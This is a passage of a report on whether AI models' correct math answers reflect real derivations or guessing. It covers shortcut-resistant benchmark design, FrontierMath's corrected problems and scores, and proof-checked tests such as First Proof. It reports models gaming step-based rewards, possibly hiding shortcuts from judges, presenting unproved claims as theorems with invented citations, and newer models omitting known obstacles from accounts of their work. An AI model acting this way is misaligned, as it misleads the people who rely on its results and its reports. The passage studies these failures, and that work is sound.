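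The strictest prompt, pre-commit, most clearly lowered the score of Claude Opus 4.7. Its adjusted score was 41.2% with the standard prompt, 44.3% with the ban-list and 33.0% with pre-commit, so the model could evidently produce more acceptable derivations than it did under pre-commit. Gemini's score barely changed, from 43.2% to 42.6%.

Mathematics gives the best support for the inference. Accuracy fell from 52.8% to 44.0% under pre-commit, while the adjusted score fell only from 41.8% to 40.6%. (The paper's introduction gives a larger fall in the adjusted score on a "challenging mathematics subset", from 41.2% to 35.2%.)

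On competition mathematics alone, the necessity prompt raised the adjusted score from 51.9% to 56.2%. Some models could apparently derive answers they would otherwise have guessed, so a model that takes a shortcut may still be able to solve the problem without one.

The models were also not very good at choosing when to abstain. Under pre-commit, they were right on 43.0% of the problems they answered, barely above their 41.5% accuracy when they answered every problem.

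Part of the fall in flagged solutions could come from models hiding shortcuts better. Ren and colleagues developed the prompts and the judges from the same expert labels, so the prompts describe much of what the judges look for. A model might persuade a judge by labelling a guessed step as "derived". The experts labelled solutions before these prompts existed, so their labels can't show how well the judges handle such cases.

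### Rewarding the derivation

Mang and colleagues changed the reward. They first trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on final answers and sorted the flaws behind its right answers into six categories. Besides the 34 unchecked conditions and 15 harmless errors mentioned earlier, they found 22 numerical coincidences, 21 generalisations from a few cases, 18 unverified assumptions and 21 "Miracle Steps", in which a confused or invalid argument suddenly produces the correct expression.

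To see where Miracle Steps come from, Mang and colleagues made the model answer without any working and collected its 64 most likely answers. These included the correct answer for 83% of the problems with Miracle Steps and 63% of the problems with other flaws. Picking 64 of the 1,000 possible AIME answers at random would include the correct one only 6.4% of the time. The researchers think the model had probably memorised some of the answers, but they note that the link with Miracle Steps is only a correlation.

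For the new reward, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a ten-point rubric for each training problem. The rubrics had to accept any valid method and require a justification for each step in the argument. Gemini then scored sample solutions, and Mang and colleagues trained another small model to imitate its scores. They used that model's scores as the reward to train a second copy of Qwen3-4B, keeping the other settings the same.

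One problem shows the kind of change that training on rubrics was meant to produce. A process reflects a point in the x-axis, moves it up by 2 and reflects it in the y-axis. After six rounds the point is at (−7, −1), and the task is to find where it started. The model trained on answers counted each of the three steps as a whole round, so it undid two rounds instead of six. It still got the right answer because every two rounds return the point to where it was. The model trained on rubrics worked out that one round takes (x, y) to (−x, 2 − y), showed that two rounds cancel out and concluded that six do too. Its only error was in an optional check at the end.

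| | Outcome reward | Rubric reward |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 problems with a right answer in 1,024 attempts | about 58% | about 84% |
| The same, with working that Gemini also approved | 26.7% | 62.6% |
| Miracle Steps | 175 | 50 |
| Right answers that human markers judged sound | 251 | 304 |
| Right answers that human markers judged unsound | 152 | 153 |

The last two rows come from a smaller sample of problems, and each model attempted each problem four times. The rubric-trained model gave 53 more sound answers, but no fewer unsound ones. The unsound share of right answers fell from 38% to 33%, which could be due to chance. On this evidence, rubric training helped the model solve more problems properly, but it may not have made a right answer much more trustworthy.

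The mix of flaws did change. Besides the fall in Miracle Steps, unchecked conditions fell from 232 to 113, while harmless errors rose from 67 to 118, perhaps because longer solutions give more chances for small mistakes. These counts exclude solutions that Gemini gave full marks under the rubric, so they omit any flaws the rubrics didn't cover.

A further complication is that Gemini wrote the rubrics, supplied the scores for training and judged the results. It agreed well with the human markers, finding 295 of 304 unsound answers and wrongly rejecting 93 of 555 sound ones, and it treated the two models alike. However, the markers could consult language models, which may have raised the agreement. Mang and colleagues also didn't test Gemini as a scorer without rubrics, so they can't separate the benefit of rubrics from that of learning from a much stronger model.

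### New ways to game the reward

Rewarding a model's intermediate steps can create new shortcuts. *Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model* (2025) reports that models trained on step-by-step scores learned to write cautious, brief solutions that contained little that the scorer would mark down. The models often analysed the given conditions carefully and then drew the wrong conclusion.

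Partial credit can also encourage a model to stop early. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes a reward for reaching five milestones in an algebra problem. If each milestone were worth a fifth of the reward, a model could earn 60% by completing three and stopping. The researchers therefore made later milestones worth exponentially more. For example, if each were worth twice the one before, the first three would earn 7/31 of the total, or about 23%.

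Other studies keep the final answer as a safeguard. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that scores for working can favour fluent but wrong solutions. Its method adjusts the scores of wrong solutions to remove this general advantage, so that the scores mainly help rank solutions with the same outcome. The method produced more right answers on the first attempt, but that doesn't show more solutions had sound reasoning.

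In *Beyond Correctness* (2025), accuracy rose and then fell as researchers gave a step-scoring model more influence over which solutions to train on. It began to fall later when they used the scores only to choose among solutions with right answers.

*FAPO* penalises right answers with flawed working. This eventually gave better results than an outcome reward alone, but gains were slow at first. *H²R* (2026) instead gives the judge a reference solution and has it check whether a proof agrees with the reference in both derivation and conclusion. This makes the judge's task easier, but a judge that follows the reference too closely could penalise a valid proof that uses another method.

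*Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) uses Lean instead of a language model to check each step of a formal proof. The model being trained earns rewards for valid steps as well as for a complete proof. Steps that follow a failed step don't count as valid, because they depend on faulty reasoning. A model can't earn the reward for a complete proof by guessing a formula from small cases, but the method works only for problems already stated in Lean.

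## Designing problems that resist extrapolation and numerical guessing

Benchmark designers can also choose problems on which shortcuts give wrong answers. If guessing rarely works, a right answer is better evidence of a derivation, even when nobody reads the working.

### What an author can change

Extrapolating from small cases requires several cases that are easy to compute and behave like the case in question. A problem writer can make the small cases hard to compute by choosing a problem where the number of possibilities grows quickly. Listing every ordering of 5 objects takes 120 steps, but listing every ordering of 12 takes about 479 million. The writer can also ask about a case beyond the point where the pattern changes. In the chord problem, the number of regions doubles with each added point up to five points, but not at the sixth.

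A problem writer can stop a solver from recognising a constant by asking for a large exact integer. The chance that two large random whole numbers have no common factor above 1 is 6/π², or about 0.6079, and a solver could recognise this constant from a numerical experiment. The problem could instead ask how many ordered pairs of whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 have no common factor above 1. The answer is 608,383, while multiplying the million possible pairs by 6/π² gives about 607,927. A program can count these pairs in seconds, so a serious version would need a much larger range.

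Another method is to combine several quantities into one answer. If a solver has a 50% chance of guessing each of three numbers correctly, and the guesses are independent, the chance of getting all three is 12.5%. But if the guesses rest on the same assumption, they will tend to be right or wrong together, and combining them adds little protection.

A solver who sets all the variables equal will get an extremal problem wrong if its best case is asymmetric. In a whole-number version of the earlier example, a, b and c are non-negative and add up to 300. The sum a²b² + b²c² + c²a² is 300,000,000 when each number is 100, but 506,250,000 at (150, 150, 0). A program could test all 45,451 possibilities, though, which would prove the answer without the intended inequality.

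Each method has costs:

| Design | Naturalness | Risk of a wrong stored answer | Effort to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive small cases | Often good, since many research problems are like this | High, because the author has few cases to test against | A long independent computation |
| Target beyond a change in the pattern | Often needs a contrived condition | Mistakes are likely near the change | Tests on both sides of the change |
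| Large exact integer | Replaces a general result with an arbitrary instance | One slip anywhere changes the answer | Easy to compare, hard to reproduce by hand |
| Several quantities combined | Usually artificial | Grows with each part | A separate check of each part |
| Asymmetric best case | Good, but tidy examples are hard to find | The author may miss a better point | A proof that nothing does better |

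The risk of a wrong stored answer grows quickly as a problem combines more quantities. If each of three parts has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, the answer is wrong about 14% of the time.

### A redesign worked through

The original problem, introduced earlier, is to add the first 1,000 odd numbers, 2m − 1 for m from 1 to 1,000. The first five running totals are 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25, and guessing n² from them gives the right answer, 1,000,000.

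The redesigned problem includes 2m − 1 only when m² + 3 and (m + 1)² + 3 have no common factor above 1. For m from 1 to 5, the pairs are (4, 7), (7, 12), (12, 19), (19, 28) and (28, 39). No pair has a common factor above 1, so the first five totals stay the same. Both numbers in the next pair, (39, 52), are multiples of 13, so the sixth total is still 25. A solver who stopped at five cases would again answer 1,000,000.

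Any common factor of the two numbers also divides their difference, 2m + 1. Since 4(m² + 3) = (2m + 1)(2m − 1) + 13, the common factor must also divide 13. Conversely, if 2m + 1 is a multiple of 13, both numbers are too. The sum therefore leaves out m = 6, 19, 32, ..., 994, which is 77 values. The missing terms are 11, 37, 63, ..., 1,987. Their average is 999, so they add up to 77 × 999 = 76,923, and the correct answer is 923,077.

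The condition makes the problem less natural and gives the author another chance to make a mistake. An author who divided 1,000 by 13 and rounded down would leave out only 76 terms and store 925,064 as the answer, so every correct solver would be marked wrong.

A model that can run code will add up the terms, which is sound but doesn't test number theory. To prevent this, the author can replace the 3 with 250,000,002 and extend the sum to m = 10¹². The prime 1,000,000,009 then replaces 13, and the first missing term is at m = 500,000,004. A plain Python loop that tests one value at a time won't get that far in 30 seconds. The fitted formula gives 10²⁴, and the correct answer is 999,999,998,999,999,991,002,000. These differ by about one part in a billion, so the redesign works only if answers are marked for an exact match.

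Even this version has a shortcut, because a model can go back to small sums and vary the number added to the squares. With 1, 4 and 7 in place of 3, the first missing terms are at m = 2, 8 and 14, and they recur every 5, 17 and 29 values. A model can easily guess that, for a number k, the missing terms start at 2k and recur every 4k + 1 values. That rule gives the right answer for k = 250,000,002 without a proof. The author could choose a k for which 4k + 1 isn't prime, since the rule then misses some terms, but a model that tested k = 2 would find the exception.

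### How FrontierMath tried to prevent guessing

Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) describe *FrontierMath*, Epoch AI's benchmark of unpublished problems from more than 60 mathematicians. Epoch AI wanted the problems to be "guessproof", with answers that are large numbers or complex mathematical objects and less than a 1% chance of guessing correctly without doing the mathematics. Reviewers checked each problem for shortcuts.

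The answers are exact integers or objects such as matrices and symbolic expressions. Under Epoch AI's current rules, a model submits a Python function called answer(), which the grader runs for up to 30 seconds, so the model can submit a calculation instead of a finished number. It can also run its own code while working. It can use up to a million tokens but has to submit once it reaches 660,000. The instructions ask for an explanation, but the grader scores only the answer.

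The 1% limit is convincing only for blind guesses at the answer, because a solver can also guess the formula behind it. A random guess is very unlikely to be 10²⁴, but anyone who fits n² to five totals will reach it. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that models can still bypass the intended reasoning because the answers are numbers or symbolic objects. Exact marking does reject near misses, such as the extrapolated guesses on Naskręcki's problem that were 6% to 7% too high.

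Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who works with Lean, compared the difficulty of writing problems that resist guessing to that of inventing an amazing compression algorithm, because one number has to stand for a large amount of correct reasoning. He made the comparison in an online discussion of the olympiad study by Petrov and colleagues. Epoch AI was offering $7,500 for each Tier 4 problem at the time.

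Problem authors also differed in how seriously they took the requirement. In a comment on *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, one contributor wrote that he had treated resistance to guessing as a critical constraint, whereas another, Daniel Litt, had said he hadn't fully internalised it. The post itself describes helping to select problems for competitions with numerical answers and finding it surprisingly hard to make them creative.

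### Errors in the stored answers

In 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues had second reviewers check a random sample of FrontierMath problems and found errors in about 1 in 20. In May 2026, however, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version, released on 12 June 2026, addressed errors in 42% of the problems by correcting 135 and removing 12, which left 338. In Tier 4, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed 7.

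Making the answers hard to guess may have contributed to these errors, because a wrong 25-digit integer is often harder for a problem's author to spot than a wrong simple closed form. If the author and the model make the same tempting assumption, the model's shortcut can also be marked correct because it matches a faulty stored answer.

In January 2026, Epoch AI fixed the wording of a public sample problem and noted that several models had been answering 281718171540, which was correct for the problem as misstated. This is some evidence that the models worked from the wording they were given, since a model that had memorised the published answer would have given that instead.

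### From about 5% to 97.6%

The best score on Tier 4 rose from about 5% at its launch in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, though the problems changed in between.

| Date | Model | Tier 4 score | Version |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Best at launch | about 5% | Original |
| October 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 10% | Original |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 31% | Original |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | Original |
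| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 88% | Corrected |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | Corrected |

The January and June scores come from The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model* and its *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Two of the 43 corrected problems are public and don't count towards the score, so 97.6% means 40 out of 41. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds this to 98%. According to henry, GPT-6 Astra later solved the remaining problem too, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning scores are now too close to the maximum to distinguish the best models.

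Part of the rise between March and June probably comes from the corrections. If none of the 19 faulty Tier 4 problems could be answered correctly under the original scoring, even a perfect solver would have scored only 62%. Epoch AI also raised the token budget tenfold in November 2025, so the earliest scores aren't strictly comparable with the later ones.

OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has the solutions to many of the problems, so its models could have learned the answers. However, Epoch AI reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the Tier 4 problems to which OpenAI had access and 55% of those that Epoch AI had kept back. This suggests that the model wasn't relying on recalled answers, but GPT-5.4 Pro is an earlier model and was tested on the uncorrected problems.

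A score of 40 out of 41 rules out blind guessing, since a guesser with a 1% chance per problem would expect to solve only 0.4 of them. A model also seems unlikely to get so many exact answers without doing a lot of correct mathematics.

The score doesn't show how many of the 40 answers had valid derivations. A model that guessed carelessly would get some problems wrong, so a model that scores near 100% can't have relied much on unreliable shortcuts. But a model that guesses a formula, tests it on extra cases and submits it only if it passes could score as well as one that proves every formula. As models get better at choosing and testing their guesses, the score becomes less useful for distinguishing guessing from proof.

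Problems that resist one generation of models may not resist the next. According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, less than 70% of FrontierMath was within reach of models in October 2025. By June 2026, Claude Fable 5 had scored 87% on the corrected Tiers 1–3.

More computing power also lets a solver compute more small cases, but how many more depends on how quickly the computation grows with the size of the case, n. If each case takes twice as much computation as the last, a thousandfold increase in computing power adds about ten cases. If the solver must search every ordering of n objects, the same increase takes it only from 12 objects to 14. If the computation grows with the square of n, the solver can reach cases about 32 times as large. Problem writers can therefore limit how much faster computers help by making the computation grow steeply with n, but this doesn't work if a model finds a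 method that avoids the search.

### Benchmarks that require a proof or a certificate

Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls the old design for reasoning benchmarks obsolete. That design combined text-only tasks, easy grading and work that experts could finish within hours. It recommends dropping at least one of these features or setting tasks that human experts can't yet do.

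Epoch AI's Open Problems benchmark, launched in January 2026, uses unsolved problems but is still easy to grade, because a program called a verifier checks each submission. One problem is to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square grid of 668 rows filled with 1s and −1s. For any two rows, multiplying the matching entries and adding the products must give zero. The verifier can check all 222,778 pairs of rows. A matrix that passes proves that one exists, even if the model found it by luck.

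This works only for some questions. As Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* points out, a program can often confirm that an object has the required properties but not that no such object exists. Likewise, in the extremal problem above, the point (150, 150, 0) shows that the expression reaches 506,250,000, but a solver still has to prove that no other point gives a larger value.

Problems that ask for certificates can also be vulnerable to extrapolation. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* gives a sample problem about constructing a network for a given size n, and notes that a construction for every n would be more valuable. A program can test a model's general recipe for particular values of n, but passing those tests doesn't prove that the recipe works for every n.

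*FrontierMath Erdős*, released in September 2026, requires a proof or disproof in Lean for each of 68 statements from Paul Erdős's work that were unsolved in August. The checker accepts a proof only if it proves exactly the stored statement and uses only permitted axioms, so the remaining risk is that a statement was mistranslated into Lean. AI wrote some of the Lean statements, and *FrontierMath Erdős* reports that Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who chose the problems, checked each of these against the original.

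Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, with a budget of $300 per problem, and that four other models solved none. It solved three more in further attempts with larger budgets. The five solutions cost over $220,000 in computing across all attempts. By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 problems in total, some outside Epoch AI's tests.

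The Erdős problems were unsolved and the Tier 4 problems had known answers, so the fall from 97.6% on Tier 4 to 3% here doesn't measure how much of the Tier 4 score came from guessing. Writing the proofs in Lean also adds difficulty. OpenAI's solution to the unit distance problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because it relied on a deep theorem that Lean's library didn't yet contain. A model could therefore find a valid proof for an Erdős problem and still run out of money before Lean accepted it.

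## Whether finding answers this way is a mathematical research skill

Mathematicians usually find a result before they prove it, often by computing cases and guessing. A high answer score may therefore reflect a research skill even when many proofs are missing. Mathematicians were arguing about the value of unproved results long before language models existed.

### Euler's sum of inverse squares

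In 1730, nobody knew the exact value of 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + .... Adding the terms directly is very slow, so in 1731 Euler rewrote the sum as (log 2)² plus a second series, 1 + 1/8 + 1/36 + 1/128 + ..., whose nth term is 1/(2ⁿ⁻¹n²). Using just fifteen terms of the second series gives 1.644934 for the original sum, correct to six decimal places.

In 1735, he announced the exact value, which he had found by treating an infinite series as if it were a polynomial. A polynomial that equals 1 at x = 0 is a product of factors (1 − x/r), one for each root r. The series for (sin x)/x is 1 − x²/6 + x⁴/120 − ..., which equals 1 at x = 0 and is zero at π, −π, 2π, −2π and so on. Euler paired the roots and wrote it as

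(1 − x²/π²)(1 − x²/4π²)(1 − x²/9π²)...

Multiplying this out gives an x² term with coefficient −(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ...)/π². That has to equal −1/6, so the sum is π²/6.

Euler's argument has a gap because the zeros of an infinite series don't determine the series. Multiplying (sin x)/x by e^(x²) changes neither its zeros nor its value at 0, but the coefficient of x² becomes 5/6. The same argument would then give −5π²/6 for the sum, even though all its terms are positive. Members of the Bernoulli family also asked whether the sine might have complex zeros that Euler had left out.

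Euler tested the method in other ways. The value π²/6 agreed with his decimal estimate of the sum. When he applied the method to 1 − sin x, it gave π/4 for 1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − ..., a value he already knew from Leibniz. The x⁴ terms gave π⁴/90, or about 1.0823, for the sum of inverse fourth powers, which is easy to confirm numerically.

In 1743, he published a proof that doesn't use the product. The integral of arcsin x/√(1 − x²) from 0 to 1 is π²/8. Expanding arcsin x as a power series and integrating term by term turns this integral into 1 + 1/9 + 1/25 + ..., the sum of 1/n² over odd n. The even terms make up a quarter of the sum over all n, so the odd terms make up three-quarters of it, and the full sum is 4/3 × π²/8 = π²/6.

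An answer checker would have given Euler's unproved 1735 solution to the Basel problem the same score as his 1743 proof. But the unproved method was arguably more valuable, because it also gives the sums of the reciprocals of fourth, sixth and all higher even powers. Euler later found a justification for the infinite product for sine that the method relied on.

### How far evidence should raise confidence

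George Pólya used Euler's discovery as a leading example in *Mathematics and Plausible Reasoning* (1954). His basic rule is that a conjecture becomes more credible when one of its consequences turns out to be true. The increase is greater if the consequence would otherwise have been unlikely or differs in kind from those already checked.

Probability theory gives the same result. Suppose Euler had given his method a 50% chance of being sound, and an unsound method had a 1% chance of producing Leibniz's value by accident. After the check, his confidence should be 0.5/(0.5 + 0.005), or about 99%. A check that an unsound method would pass half the time should raise his confidence only to 67%. Pólya thought that his rules determine whether confidence should rise or fall, but that reasonable people can disagree about how much.

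By these rules, a solver who has fitted a formula to five small cases gains more from a different kind of test than from a sixth case. Pólya's own conjecture had passed every numerical check when a different kind of test, Ingham's work, gave mathematicians reason to doubt it.

Terence Tao's essay *There's more to mathematics than rigour and proofs* describes how mathematicians learn to use intuition. Students begin with informal reasoning from examples, then learn to work formally, and finally return to intuition with the formal theory to support it. In Tao's view, rigour should remove bad intuitions and sharpen good ones. A mathematician at the last stage can usually turn an informal argument into a proof, or find out why it fails.

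Tao's account supports guessing as a skill, but only for a solver who can also check the guess. Ho and colleagues describe a case in which o3-mini-high relied on its own unproved conjecture and got the right answer, but the right answer isn't evidence that the model could have checked the conjecture.

### What unproved results cost other mathematicians

Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn argued in *Theoretical Mathematics* (1993) that speculation is valuable but becomes harmful when people present it as established. Later researchers then can't tell what they can rely on, and they have little reason to fill the gaps if the original author has already taken the credit.

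Jaffe and Quinn therefore proposed that speculative work should use "conjecture" instead of "theorem", "predict" instead of "show" and "supporting argument" instead of "proof". They also proposed reserving much of the credit for whoever supplies the proof.

If an argument depends on ten earlier results, each with an independent 95% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60%. If nine are proved and the tenth is labelled as a guess, anyone using the argument knows which one to check, whereas without labels they would have to check all ten.

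Jaffe and Quinn's examples included William Thurston, who had announced a major theorem about three-dimensional spaces without publishing a full proof. In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), he replied that mathematicians aim to advance human understanding, and that proving theorems is only part of this. Earlier in his career, he had proved many theorems about foliations, which divide a space into layers, and other mathematicians then left the subject. When he worked on three-dimensional spaces, he put more effort into teaching people how to think about them.

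*First Proof* gives some support to this view. It credits Thurston's new way of thinking about geometric objects with helping to make Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture possible. But Thurston's reply doesn't support the case for a model that submits only a number, because the number explains nothing. A proof doesn't necessarily bring understanding either. Thurston pointed to the computer proof of the four-colour theorem, which left many mathematicians dissatisfied although few doubted the result.

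Zeilberger defended unproved results on different grounds in *Theorems for a Price* (1993). He expected complete certainty to become too expensive for many results and imagined a future paper announcing that the Goldbach conjecture is true with probability above 0.99999, with a price for settling it completely. (The conjecture states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.)

For some results, such a probability has an exact meaning. Suppose a solver wants to check whether two polynomials of degree at most 100 are equal. If they differ, they give the same value for at most 100 inputs. A whole number chosen at random from 1 to 100,000 therefore has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of being one of those inputs, and four numbers chosen independently have at most a 1 in a trillion chance of all being among them.

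That guarantee depends on knowing the degree and choosing the values at random. Checking the Goldbach conjecture for the first trillion even numbers gives no comparable bound, because no known result limits where a counterexample could occur. Zeilberger's argument therefore justifies relying on some numerical evidence, but not on a formula fitted to a few small cases.

### Three abilities behind one score

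These arguments concern three different abilities: producing good conjectures, knowing how well supported they are, and proving them. A final-answer score doesn't separate them. For example, these three imaginary solvers would each score 60% on a set of ten problems:

| What the solver submits | Right | Wrong | What a colleague gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six proofs and four blanks | 6 | 0 | Six results to build on |
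| Ten guesses, each labelled "about 60% likely" | 6 | 4 | Ten leads worth checking |
| Ten guesses, each presented as a theorem | 6 | 4 | Ten claims, with no warning that four are false |

The second solver is weak at proof but could be a useful collaborator. The third makes equally good guesses but misleads anyone who relies on them.

The first ability is the hardest to test in full. HorizonMath tests part of it by accepting unproved formulas, but its problems specify what to look for. Choosing which question to ask is a larger part of research. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) write that finding the right definitions and interesting conjectures is at least as important as proving those conjectures, and that they have no concrete proposal for measuring AI systems' ability to find either.

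### The First Proof tests

The First Proof project tests proofs. Mathematicians contribute problems from their own research that they have solved but not published, so a model can't look up the solutions.

*Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) points out that a claim about AI's ability in mathematics can leave out several details, including which tools were used, at what expense, with how much supervision and with what success rate. Some of these were unknown in the first round, in February 2026, when anyone could try the ten problems for a week. According to the Harvard Mathematics Department's *first proofs second batch of math problems test ai*, models collectively solved at least six, but some solutions were nearly impossible to check and it was often unclear how much people had helped. OpenAI's *first proof submissions* acknowledges that for some problems people chose the best of a few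 attempts.

The organisers ran the next two rounds themselves, with no human help for the systems. Some systems were harnesses, programs that call a model many times and check its work.

| Round | System | Main models | Correct out of 10 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | ProofCouncil | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 | $3,186 |
| June 2026 | UCLA Moonshot | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $4,799 |
| June 2026 | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $117 |
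| June 2026 | Momus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | about $1,014 |
| October 2026 | ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra and others | 9 | $1,888 |
| October 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | 7 | $36 |
| October 2026 | MerLean | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 | not given |
| October 2026 | Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 | not given |
| October 2026 | Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 | about $2,000 |

The June counts include solutions that needed only minor revisions. First Proof (2026) implies that ProofCouncil solved seven problems in June, one more than the published decisions show. The extra one may be problem 6, for which a technical fault prevented ProofCouncil from submitting anything. Momus also had software faults.

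The scores rose between rounds, but the problems and the marking changed too. The June problems were also hard by design, since none of the models the organisers tried in advance had solved any. Even so, some systems can clearly prove new results. ProofCouncil correctly proved problem 5 in June, about a random process, using a different method from the contributors', and part of its argument proved a stronger result than theirs.

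### Guesses presented as theorems

*First Proof*'s authors also described how models failed on the first ten problems. From their comments, Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026), in *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, identify four types of failure:

- inventing a citation
- asserting an unproved claim as background knowledge
- solving an easier problem than the one set
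- getting each local step right without checking that the steps fit together.

The second type is the closest to a shortcut. One problem is to determine whether two probability distributions from quantum field theory give probability zero to exactly the same events. They don't, but a model started from a false claim, which it described as "a fundamental result in constructive field theory". Its deduction from that claim was valid, but the answer was wrong because the claim was false.

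Banerjee and Bhattacharjee also tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much weaker model than those in the table. They found that all eight of its proofs relied on at least one unsupported claim, but they could not confirm that any citation was invented. A search for phrases such as "well-known" and "standard argument", followed by a check with a language model, caught the problem in only four of the eight proofs. One person judged the proofs, so the study is better evidence that this failure exists than of how common it is.

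The June referees found the same habit in stronger systems. These systems often wrote out routine steps in great detail and skipped the hardest step, sometimes citing papers that didn't contain the claimed result.

Problem 3 shows how this would affect an answer score. It concerns a weighted average of independent variables, each of which is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The task is to find every p for which the average is at least p with probability at least p, whatever the weights. p = 0.4 fails because, with three equal weights, the average is at least 0.4 only when two or more of the variables are 1, and the probability of that is 35.2%, less than the required 40%. The contributors suspect that the inequality holds for every p up to 1/3, but they could prove it only up to 10⁻⁴⁶.

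ChatGPT 5.5 Pro claimed a proof for the whole range up to 1/3. The proof relied on a lemma at least as strong as a form of an open conjecture and cited sources that don't contain the lemma, so the referees rejected it. ProofCouncil proved the inequality only for certain fractions, such as 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5, and passed. An answer checker that used the suspected range as its reference answer would probably have scored the rejected solution higher.

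The answers to Problem 4, about maps between four-dimensional boxes, show the difference between the second ability and the third. ProofCouncil made some progress and clearly labelled its proof as incomplete. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro deduced the answer from a theorem almost identical to the problem, which it attributed to a paper that doesn't contain it. The referees rejected both answers, but another mathematician could safely build only on ProofCouncil's.

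The prompts may account for some of this difference. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's prompt, which OpenAI supplied, included the instruction "do not return until a complete proof is achieved". This discourages a model from admitting that it is stuck.

In October, First Proof introduced negative marks to encourage systems to leave a problem blank when they couldn't solve it. The scale runs from −1 to 1, and a blank scores 0.

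According to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), Siege declined to answer five of the ten problems and got three of the other five right. Declining avoided up to five wrong submissions, but the solutions Siege submitted were no more reliable than those of GPT-6 Astra, which got seven out of ten right. With so few problems, the difference between 60% and 70% could easily be due to chance.

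Newer models can be less open about gaps in their work. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that both were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when describing what they had done. This finding isn't specific to mathematics.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased, unnamed model. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that they contain solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. Many came with Lean proofs. thezvi (2026) writes in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model attempted about 4,000 problems, so the manuscripts contain results on roughly 9% of them.

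Three manuscripts had been withdrawn by the time thezvi wrote, and none of them had a Lean proof. This fits the expectation that Lean removes most errors in the argument, though three cases are too few to estimate an error rate.

Someone still has to check that each Lean statement matches the open problem and judge whether the result matters. SiliconANGLE (2026) made the second point in August about ten earlier OpenAI results. If the statements match, the manuscripts with Lean proofs are strong evidence of the third ability, even if the model began with a guess.

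They are much weaker evidence about how the model found the results. OpenAI reports that a single prompt to a single agent produced nearly every paper. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that people should treat such claims as unverified until others can use the model and replicate the results.

In October 2025, an OpenAI executive claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but the model had found existing papers that solved them, which the keeper of the problem list didn't know about. The answers were sound, but the executive was wrong to describe them as new.

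The release is also weak evidence on whether the model can recognize when it has a proof. thezvi quotes part of a prompt that told the model to resolve a problem and present a full solution even if the problem was "open". To judge this ability, we would need to know how often the model reported failure, and how often it presented a false proof, on the roughly 3,600 other problems.

*Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) instead tests models on a random sample of conjectures by human mathematicians, which avoids judging the models only by their successes. As with OpenAI's 4,000 problems, the models were given these conjectures, so neither project tests whether a model can find a question worth asking.

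The release also revived Thurston's question about understanding. According to the Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, more than two dozen Fields medallists had already signed an open letter warning that the industry's rush to solve problems threatened the purpose of mathematics. The First Proof results partly support this concern. In October, ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten problems, but the referees gave about a third of its solutions negative marks for exposition.
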